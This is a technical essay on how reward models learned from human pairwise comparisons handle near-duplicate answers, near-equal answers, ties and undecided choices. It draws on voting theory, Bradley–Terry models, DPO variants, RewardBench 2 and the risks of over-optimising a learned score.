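In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman introduced independence of clones to voting theory. It requires that adding candidates who closely resemble one another not change the outcome of an election in any important way. Procaccia and colleagues adapt this requirement to reward models. They represent each answer as a point in space, for example with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts lie close together. An approximate clone is an answer that is very close to an existing one and that people value almost the same.

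A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of answers and any tolerance δ above 0, there is a distance ε above 0 with the following property. Whenever we add an answer within ε of an existing one,

- the two answers receive scores within δ of each other, and
- no existing answer's score changes by more than δ.

The definition assumes that the data match the population's true choice rates both before and after the addition. Otherwise the new comparisons might correct a mistake in the old ones, in which case the scores should change.

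Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard regularised model is not robust. Their counterexample has three answers, a, b and c. Forty per cent of people rank a above b above c, 30 per cent rank c above a above b, and 30 per cent rank b above c above a. Choosing between two answers, people pick the one they rank higher 91 per cent of the time if the two are adjacent in their ranking, and 99 per cent of the time if they are first and last. Overall, 64 per cent of choices favour a over b, 64 per cent favour b over c, and 55 per cent favour c over a.

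| Answer | Average win rate | After adding a copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| c | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Adding the copy of c moves b into first place because b's comfortable win over c and a's narrow loss to c now each count twice. The copy is exact and people choose between it and c at random, which protected A in the earlier illustration but does not protect a here.

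Many developers replace the choice rates for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues note that this ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which is Copeland's voting rule. This rule would keep A ahead of B in the first illustration, because A wins two contests and B wins one. But it would not help in the example with three groups. There, a, b and c win one contest each at first, but after we add the copy, b wins two and ranks first.

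### Giving crowded answers less weight

To solve this problem, Procaccia and colleagues propose dividing the space of possible answers into Voronoi cells, each containing all the points closer to one observed answer than to any other. They then weight each answer by its cell's share of the whole space.

In their example, the space is a square and the answers lie at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1) gives the copy a weight of about 0.395 and leaves the original with 0.025. Together they have 0.42, only a little more than the original had alone. The other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

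The weighted estimator multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers and also weights the penalty on each score. It therefore ranks answers by their weighted average win rate. If the observed answers are spread evenly over the space, it gives the same scores as the standard method. In effect, it estimates what the standard method would produce from data on every possible answer, using the nearest observed answer in place of each missing one.

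Weights also avoid the problem with merging near-duplicates, which could turn a long series of answers, like the 401 cups of coffee, into one. With weights, no one has to decide where one answer ends and another begins.

The weighted estimator is robust to approximate clones if there is a limit on how fast each person's utilities can change with the distance between answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, this means that people choose almost evenly between very close copies, so the theorem does not cover a unanimous preference for B over B′. Suppose that A has a weight of 1/2 and that B and B′ have 1/4 each. If we count self-comparisons as half a win, A's weighted average is 0.55 with or without the copy. B's is 0.45 without the copy, and stays at 0.45 if people choose between the copies at random. But if everyone chooses B over B′, B's average rises to 0.575 and it overtakes A. With the weights,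 this reversal requires more than 90 per cent of people to choose B over B′, compared with 80 per cent without them. The method therefore does not fully protect against copies whose differences are slight but obvious.

### An experiment with descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". They used the language model GPT-4o mini to write short descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and then to simulate people choosing between them. Of these simulated people, 40 per cent liked romance best and food least, 30 per cent liked food best and art least, and 30 per cent liked art best and romance least. These preferences follow the same pattern as in the proof, with romance as a, art as b and food as c.

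Two datasets each contained 1,000 comparisons between descriptions. The first covered the three topics, and the second added "restaurants" as a fourth, so about half of its descriptions were about food or restaurants. The researchers trained neural networks to score the descriptions from their embeddings. With the standard method, romance had the highest average score in the first dataset, and art had the highest in the second. With the weighted method, the average scores hardly changed between the datasets.

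A rough calculation explains the reversal. If people always chose the topic they liked better, romance would beat art 70 per cent of the time but lose to food 60 per cent of the time, and art would beat food 70 per cent of the time. When the three topics are equally common, the average win rate is 0.53 for romance and 0.50 for art. If food is twice as common as each of the others, romance falls to 0.50 and art rises to 0.55.

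The experiment shows that the problem can occur outside the theorem's ideal conditions, since each description appeared in only one comparison and a neural network did the scoring. It does not show how common the problem is, because it used only one prompt and no real people, and the researchers chose preferences that would make the extra topic matter. They note that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not fall into such distinct categories. A description of restaurants is also a much looser copy of a description of food than a paraphrase would be, so the experiment provides little evidence about slight preferences between nearly identical texts.

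Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies in real data because a language model often gives the same few answers in many wordings. The number of versions of each answer depends on how developers sampled and filtered them as well as on what people want. Halpern and colleagues suggest that this could become a larger problem as models get better at paraphrasing fluently.

### When one word reverses the meaning

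Similar texts do not always have similar value. "You can take these two medicines together" and "You cannot take these two medicines together" differ by one word, and an embedding may place them close together. But if the medicines are dangerous in combination, the second sentence is good advice and following the first could kill someone.

The theorem assumes that, for some number K, a person's utilities for two answers never differ by more than K times the distance between the answers. One pair of sentences cannot refute this, because any two texts at different points satisfy it if K is large enough. But a larger K makes the guarantee weaker. Suppose two sentences are 0.1 apart and someone's utilities for them differ by 5. K must then be at least 50, and we can be sure that two answers differ in utility by at most 0.1 only if they are within 0.002 of each other. Harmless paraphrases may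 well be further apart than that.

If each answer has its own score, the weighted estimator can still score the two sentences very differently, because people will choose the safe advice. But it gives both less weight, as if one largely repeated the other. A comparison between the dangerous advice and a third answer would then count for less, even though it may be one of the most informative in the data.

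A different embedding could help, but someone has to decide which differences it should preserve. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only for a given embedding, distance measure and space of possible answers, so developers have to specify when two answers count as close. That decision resembles deciding when Maurice's two weeks at home count as different outcomes. The choice of space may matter too. In the Paris experiment, Procaccia and colleagues used a cube with as many dimensions as the embedding. Most points in such a cube presumably correspond to no text, though the team reports similar results with other spaces. Damien Berriaud and Roger Wattenhofer (2026) have studied clone-robust weights for the related problem of combining AI benchmarks that partly duplicate one another.

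Most reward models in use compute an answer's score from features of its text instead of setting each score independently, which makes near-copies difficult to separate. If the score is a weighted sum of features and two answers' feature vectors are only 0.01 apart, their scores can differ by 1 only if the weight vector has a length of at least 100. Halpern and colleagues also describe a theorem by Ge and others (2024) showing that the best-fitting linear model can rank an answer below one that everyone likes less, because that ranking fits other comparisons better. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended the result to more flexible models. A unanimous slight preference can therefore have no influence when scores depend on a few features, even though it can have too much when scores are unrestricted.

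### Choosing without a score

Some newer methods do not use scores. One is the maximal lottery, which picks an answer at random. Its probabilities are set so that, against any other lottery, at least as many people on average prefer its answer as prefer the other's. If one answer wins a majority against each of the others, the lottery always gives that answer. In the first illustration, it always gives A, whether or not the data include B′ and however people choose between the copies. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training a language model.

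According to Halpern and colleagues, adding exact clones leaves maximal lotteries unchanged, but adding approximate clones can affect them no matter how close the copies are. Suppose there are only two answers, B and B′. If 50.1 per cent of people prefer B′, the maximal lottery always gives B′. If the figure falls to 49.9 per cent, the lottery always gives B. An arbitrarily slight majority determines the answer, but the two answers here are nearly identical, so a mistake would do little harm. The method also does not use a utility function, because it produces the probability of giving each answer rather than a measure of how good the answer is.

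## Comparisons between almost equal answers

Near-copies distort a reward model's scores by changing which comparisons count. Almost equal answers are hard to rank even when the data contain no copies, because people's choices give little information about which answer is better. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by a small utility gap, g. Developers can show the pair to many people and keep the answer that most of them choose. They can use the Bradley–Terry model to calculate how many people they need to ask and how much utility they lose if the majority is wrong.

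### How many comparisons a small gap needs

For a small utility gap g, a person chooses A with probability close to 1/2 + g/4, because the logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 at zero. With a gap of 0.01, the person chooses A 50.25 per cent of the time.

The majority fails to favour A only if A's share of n independent choices is at least g/4 below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the probability of this to

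e^(−2n(g/4)²) = e^(−ng²/8).

To keep this at 5 per cent or less, ng²/8 must be at least ln 20, or about 3, so n must be at least about 24/g². The approximation 1/2 + g/4 is too high for large gaps, so the table uses the exact probabilities.

| Gap | Share who choose A | Comparisons for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 28 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 240,000 |

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates how many comparisons are needed. A direct calculation shows that 11 are enough for a gap of 1, and about 108,000 for a gap of 0.01. With either method, halving a small gap quadruples the number of comparisons.

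Choosing the worse of two answers whose utilities differ by 0.01 loses only 0.01 of utility. If developers ask 100 people which answer is better and follow the majority, their expected loss is at most about 0.034, whatever the gap. The expected loss is highest at a gap of 0.15, where the majority is wrong about 23 per cent of the time. At smaller gaps, the majority is wrong more often but each mistake loses less, and at larger gaps, mistakes become rare enough that the expected loss falls.

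Small losses can still add up. A thousand wrong choices at a gap of 0.01 make a total loss of 10. If the losses fall on a thousand different users, each gets a slightly worse answer and has no reason to complain. But if developers revise one answer a thousand times and each revision makes it worse by 0.01, the losses build up as they did for the self-torturer. According to the model, only about one person in 22,000 would choose the final version over the original. This requires mistakes that consistently make the answer worse. If the mistakes were random, some revisions would be improvements and would offset the others.

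### Consistent choices about trivial differences

The Bradley–Terry model can estimate a large gap for a trivial difference, as it did with the choice between $10.01 and $10. Suppose two answers are identical except for a typing error in one, and 99 per cent of people choose the clean one. The estimated gap is 4.6. In another pair, one answer gives the wrong dose of a medicine, but only 70 per cent of people notice and choose the other. The estimated gap is 0.85, so on these scores the typing error is more than five times as bad as the wrong dose.

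If everyone chooses the clean answer, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is infinite. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) addresses this problem. Finite best-fitting scores exist only if, however we divide the options into two groups, some option in each group has been chosen over an option in the other. When this condition fails, the paper adds a penalty, as developers of reward models usually do. The size of the gap then depends on the penalty as well as on the choices.

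The same weakness affects comparisons that involve no human judgement. *Statistical Models for the Analysis of Optimization Algorithms with Benchmark Functions* (2020) uses the model to rank computer algorithms and notes that the model does not account for the size of the differences between them. An algorithm that wins every run by a tiny margin looks just as dominant as one that wins every run easily.

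Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on chosen and rejected answers without first fitting a separate reward model, has the same problem. The chatbot's own probabilities act as the scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give a formula for the ideal result. If a share γ of people prefer A to B, training should multiply the chatbot's odds of giving A rather than B by

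(γ/(1 − γ))^(1/k),

where k is the weight of a penalty for departing from the original chatbot. When people are evenly split, the odds do not change. When 99 per cent agree and k is 0.1, training should multiply the odds by 99¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, even if the agreement is about a typing error. Real training stops well before that, but the method has no way to recognise that a unanimous preference is slight.

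### Two good answers compared with a bad one

Developers cannot compare every pair, so they rely on the model to predict the other comparisons. Suppose people have compared two good answers, A and B, only with a bad answer, C. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A over B are the odds of A over C divided by the odds of B over C. If A and B each beat C 98 times in 100, the model predicts an even split. If A instead beats C 99 times, the model predicts that 67 per cent of people would choose A over B.

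Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study this sensitivity. Let p be the probability of choosing A over C, and q the probability of choosing C over B. A small change in p changes the predicted probability of A over B by

q(1 − q)/(p + q − 2pq − 1)²

times as much. When p and q are both one half, this factor is 1. When p is 0.99 and q is 0.02, it is about 22. In their example, q stays at 0.02 while two models learn slightly different values of p, 0.9999 and 0.9801. The first model predicts that 99.5 per cent of people would choose A over B, and the second predicts 50.1 per cent. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the factor can be as large as we like when the probabilities are close enough to 0 or 1. The proof covers any smooth model in which the probability of a choice increases with the difference between two scores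 and approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes.

They also trained a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with DPO on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In one set-up, the data favoured dogs over birds 99 per cent of the time and never compared dogs with cats. The researchers varied the share favouring birds over cats from 0 to 100 per cent, then asked the trained chatbot 200 times for each preference missing from the data. Fairly small changes in the data could move a learned preference from almost never to almost always. When the data favoured neither animal in the first pair, the missing preference tended to change in proportion to the varied share, according to Xu and Kankanhalli's slides on the work. Some of the jumps occurred where the theory does not predict them, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the chatbot's existing biases and to difficulties in training. The experiment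 is stronger evidence for the general warning than for the exact formula.

Near-equal answers are therefore worth comparing directly, even though each comparison is noisy. With 100 direct choices between A and B, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.2. If developers instead compare A and B 100 times each with a worse answer, C, and both win 98 per cent of the time, the standard error is about 1.0. This indirect method would need about 50 times as many choices in total as the direct comparison to match its precision.

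Xu and Kankanhalli describe a trade-off between representing very strong preferences faithfully and keeping predictions stable. Weakening strong preferences may be sensible for a general-purpose chatbot, but less so for a model used only to suppress unsafe answers. Asking people to rank three or more answers at once also makes predictions more stable, although these rankings cost more to collect.

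### Letting people call a tie

Developers often discard close comparisons. The developers of Llama 3, quoted by Chen and colleagues, left out pairs with similar responses when they applied DPO. The developers of Qwen2 paired the answer that their reward model rated highest with the one it rated lowest. Both practices produce clear labels, but they don't train the model to rank answers that are almost equal.

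Statisticians have long had models that accept "about the same" as an answer. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces them to Glenn and David, who added a threshold to an older model of comparisons in 1960. Rao and Kupper added one to the Bradley–Terry model in 1967. If d is A's score minus B's, then

- P(A wins) = 1/(1 + e^(α − d)),
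- P(B wins) = 1/(1 + e^(α + d)),

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. The threshold α plays the same part as the coffee drinker's, except that the choices are also noisy. In 1970 Davidson proposed a model without a threshold, in which the probabilities of A winning, B winning and a tie are in the ratio

e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : 2ν,

where ν determines how common ties are. Chen and colleagues set α to ln 3 and ν to 1, so that equally good answers tie half the time in both models. The probabilities, in per cent, are then as follows.

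| Gap | Rao–Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 / 50 / 25 | 25 / 50 / 25 |
| 1 | 47.5 / 41.5 / 10.9 | 38.7 / 47.0 / 14.3 |
| 4 | 94.8 / 4.6 / 0.6 | 77.6 / 21.0 / 1.4 |

The models differ mainly in the answers that are not ties. In Davidson's model, these answers follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry odds, as if each person first decided whether to express a preference and then decided which. In Rao and Kupper's model, the threshold makes them more one-sided, so that with a very small gap g they behave like Bradley–Terry choices with a gap of 1.5g.

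Allowing ties affects how many comparisons developers need to find the better of two near-equal answers. In Davidson's model, half the judgements are ties, which don't show which answer is better, so the number needed for a gap of 0.01 doubles to 480,000. In Rao and Kupper's model, it falls slightly, to about 213,000. A tie option therefore doesn't greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed to detect a slight preference. It is more useful when each pair gets only one judgement, because a single tie is evidence that the gap is small, whereas a single forced choice indicates only which answer might be better.

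The estimated size of a slight preference also depends on how ties are treated. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a method used for Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, that counts a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose 30 per cent of people choose A, 20 per cent choose B and 50 per cent call a tie. Counting half-wins gives a gap of 0.20 on the log-odds scale, while Rao and Kupper's model gives 0.27 and Davidson's gives 0.41. All three put A ahead, but Davidson's estimate is about twice the half-win estimate.

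Chen and colleagues tested both tie models in versions of DPO. For Chinese-to-English translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically against a reference translation. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better translation labelled as the winner, worsened the results. With either tie model, adding these pairs did not cause the same loss of quality, and the trained model stayed closer to the original. Results were similar in a summarisation task.

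They then measured the score gaps on pairs they had not used in training. The table gives the averages and standard deviations for their weakest penalty, k = 0.1.

| Method | Gap on clear pairs | Gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper version | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
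| Davidson version | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The average of 0.7 in the first row is misleadingly small, because large positive and negative gaps cancel out. A gap of 13.2 corresponds to odds of about 540,000 to 1. After training on clear pairs only, the model very strongly preferred one translation over the other in most of the tied pairs. The Rao–Kupper version reduced the spread to a tenth, but also reduced the average gap on clear pairs from 8.2 to 2.9.

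The tied pairs in this experiment came from an automatic score, which may miss differences that a reader would care about. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applies a tie model to preference learning more generally, but it also leaves data with human-labeled ties to future work. A tie label can mean either that two answers are equally good or that people cannot compare them. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) model incomparability separately in *Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*.

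### Graded labels, margins and response times

Asking people how much better one answer is seems a more direct way to separate strength from consistency. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training chatbots, Lambert describes two such scales. A five-point scale of the kind used by Chatbot Arena runs from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. The eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude has no tie option, so people must favor one answer. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which gives "A is much better" and "A is slightly better" the same label.

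Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, was an early exception. People labelled the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, and the developers trained the reward model to minimise

ln(1 + e^(m − d)),

where d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's and m is a margin that increases with the label. One version used margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3, after finding that it helped less as the amount of data increased.

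A margin pushes clearly different answers further apart but does not keep similar ones close together. Training widens the gap d between two answers with a force of 1/(1 + e^(d − m)), where m is the margin. At a gap of 1, the force is 0.50 for an answer labelled significantly better and 0.27 for one labelled negligibly better. Both forces weaken as the gap grows but never reach zero, so even if everyone agrees that one answer is only negligibly better, the best-fitting gap is infinite. Chen and colleagues point out that a fixed margin is equivalent to the Rao–Kupper model without its tied pairs, which are what pull gaps back towards zero.

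Developers could instead give each label a target probability. If "slightly better" meant a 60 per cent chance of winning, the best-fitting gap would be 0.41, no matter how many people gave that label. The typing error would then get a small gap and the wrong dose a large one, if people who noticed the wrong dose labelled it as much worse. However, somebody has to choose the targets, and people may use the words differently.

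Response times could provide similar information without extra questions, since people tend to hesitate when they are nearly indifferent. In the drift–diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions, a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. We can estimate the strength of the evidence by counting each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1, then dividing the average choice by the average time. If everyone chooses A after two seconds for one pair and after eight seconds for another, the first estimate is four times the second. Both estimates are finite, although the choices alone would give an infinite gap for both pairs.

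But quick choices may only show that a difference is easy to see. People quickly and consistently choose $10.01 over $10, and they can spot a typing error much faster than a wrong dose. When answers are long, people also spend most of the response time reading. Response times are therefore more useful for comparing hard judgements of the same kind than for separating trivial differences from important ones.

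### Testing the scores of equally good answers

Most tests of reward models check only whether the better answer gets the higher score. A model can pass them while scoring one of two equally good answers far above the other. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) added a set of 102 prompts, called Ties, to detect this. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, so it has seven correct answers.

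The score for this part combines two conditions. Every correct answer should have a higher utility than every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers should exceed the gap between the highest and lowest correct ones. Suppose "red" and "green" are correct and "brown" is incorrect. A model that gives red 6, green 5.5 and brown 3 satisfies both conditions, because green is 2.5 above brown and 0.5 below red. A model that gives red 12, green 5 and brown 3 satisfies only the first, because green is 2 above brown but 7 below red. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number doesn't affect whether either condition holds, which is sensible because the unit of utility is arbitrary.

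A model's overall result did not reliably predict how it handled ties. Among the leading models, the one with the highest overall average (84.1) scored 81.2 on Ties, while the best Ties score was 90.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 75.4 as a judge but scored 67.2 on Ties. Malik and colleagues argue that the second condition matters in training because a chatbot should gain more from becoming correct than from favouring one correct answer over the others. In the idealised training described earlier, with β again at 10, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of "red" over "green" by about 22,000. The chatbot then practically stops saying "green", although no single answer is worse.

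The Ties test checks for exaggerated preferences but not for the ability to detect slight ones, so a reward model that gave every correct answer exactly the same score would do perfectly even if people slightly preferred some of them. The test is a useful complement to ordinary accuracy, but some researchers who use the benchmark leave it out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes Ties because it does not fit the paper's evaluation setting. So does *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), in which a language model rates four answers from 1 to 10 and passes only if the correct answer alone gets the highest score. Counting ties as failures is reasonable when only one answer is correct, but the rule gives no credit for recognising near-equality. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) instead starts its judge with a written instruction to keep the scores of correct answers close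 together and reserve larger gaps for errors.

### When people cannot decide

Forced choices cause a different problem when people are torn between the options. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person with several priorities that may conflict. She may be unable to say whether a runaway trolley should spare her mother or a thousand strangers because she finds strong reasons on both sides. If the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, she may have no reason to prefer either. If she has to choose, the label in both cases looks like any other.

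Flanigan and Si simulated people who compare candidates for some benefit on five features, such as need or age, and weight each feature according to their priorities. They used a learning program to estimate the weights from forced choices, assuming that the Bradley–Terry model was correct. They compared three ways an undecided person might choose. The losses below are shares of the utility at stake.

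| How undecided people choose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favour the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Coin tosses did the least harm on average because they added noise without favouring any feature. Choosing similar candidates did the most harm because the program treated the resemblance as something people valued. All three rules did serious harm in their worst cases, so a low average loss does not guarantee that the learned weights are safe for every decision.

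The results improved greatly when people could say they were undecided. At an intermediate level of indecision, the program's error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions (the largest possible error is 2). After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. If the program dropped the undecided answers, as developers do when they discard similar pairs, the error was 0.34.

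A tie between two answers is informative here because the same weights affect every question. Suppose one answer is better than the other by 0.3 on the first feature and worse by 0.1 on the second. If the person cannot decide between them, the second feature probably has about three times the weight of the first. A clear choice would show only whether the ratio is above or below three. If the answers were unrelated and each had its own score, we could not learn anything about other pairs from a tie.

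Asking people whether they were torn or indifferent barely sped up learning. The answer could still matter for deciding what to do, since a person torn over a decision about her mother's life would accept a coin toss less readily than someone indifferent between two sandwiches.

These results come from simulations that assumed people report indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Real people might choose "undecided" to avoid thinking hard. The program also picked the most informative questions it could, so the gain may be smaller with randomly chosen pairs. When indecision was very common, perfect forced choices sometimes worked better. An "undecided" button is promising, but it needs to be tested with real people.

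### Choosing the highest score among many near-ties

Developers with a learned score may generate a thousand answers and keep the one that scores highest. If all the answers are within 0.01 of the best in true utility, users lose at most 0.01, however inaccurate the scores are. When the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed around zero, the largest of the thousand errors averages about 3.2 standard deviations. The winning score will therefore look impressive even though the answer is little or no better than the rest, and developers would be wrong to report that score as an improvement.

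The danger comes from errors in the same direction, especially if the search can reach answers outside the range that people compared. Suppose people compare answers that differ in length by at most 20 words. They choose the longer one 51 per cent of the time when it has 20 extra words, which implies a reward gap of 0.04. A reward model that adds up features learns a bonus of 0.002 per word, so it predicts a gain of 4 for an answer with 2,000 extra words.

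Now suppose the true value of w extra words is

0.002w − 0.000002w².

Adding 20 words to an answer has a true value of 0.0392, and the reward model estimates 0.04. The true value peaks at 0.5 with 500 extra words and falls to −4 with 2,000. The reward model is nearly perfect on every pair that people compared, but it scores the answer with 2,000 extra words highest, at 4, which is wrong by 8. More data of the same kind would hardly help, because it would take at least tens of millions of comparisons to tell 0.0392 from 0.04.

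Lambert warns that optimising too hard amplifies subtle biases in preference data. The example shows how this can happen when each bias is too slight to matter in any comparison people made. Besides length, any feature that varies little in the comparisons but can vary a lot in the chatbot's answers could have the same effect, and the developers may not have thought to measure it.

Testing the recommended answer directly takes far fewer comparisons. If the answer with 2,000 extra words is worse than the original by 4, about 98 per cent of people will choose the original, and a dozen comparisons are enough to reveal the mistake. Developers therefore do not have to measure every slight preference precisely, as long as they keep comparing the recommended answers with the originals.
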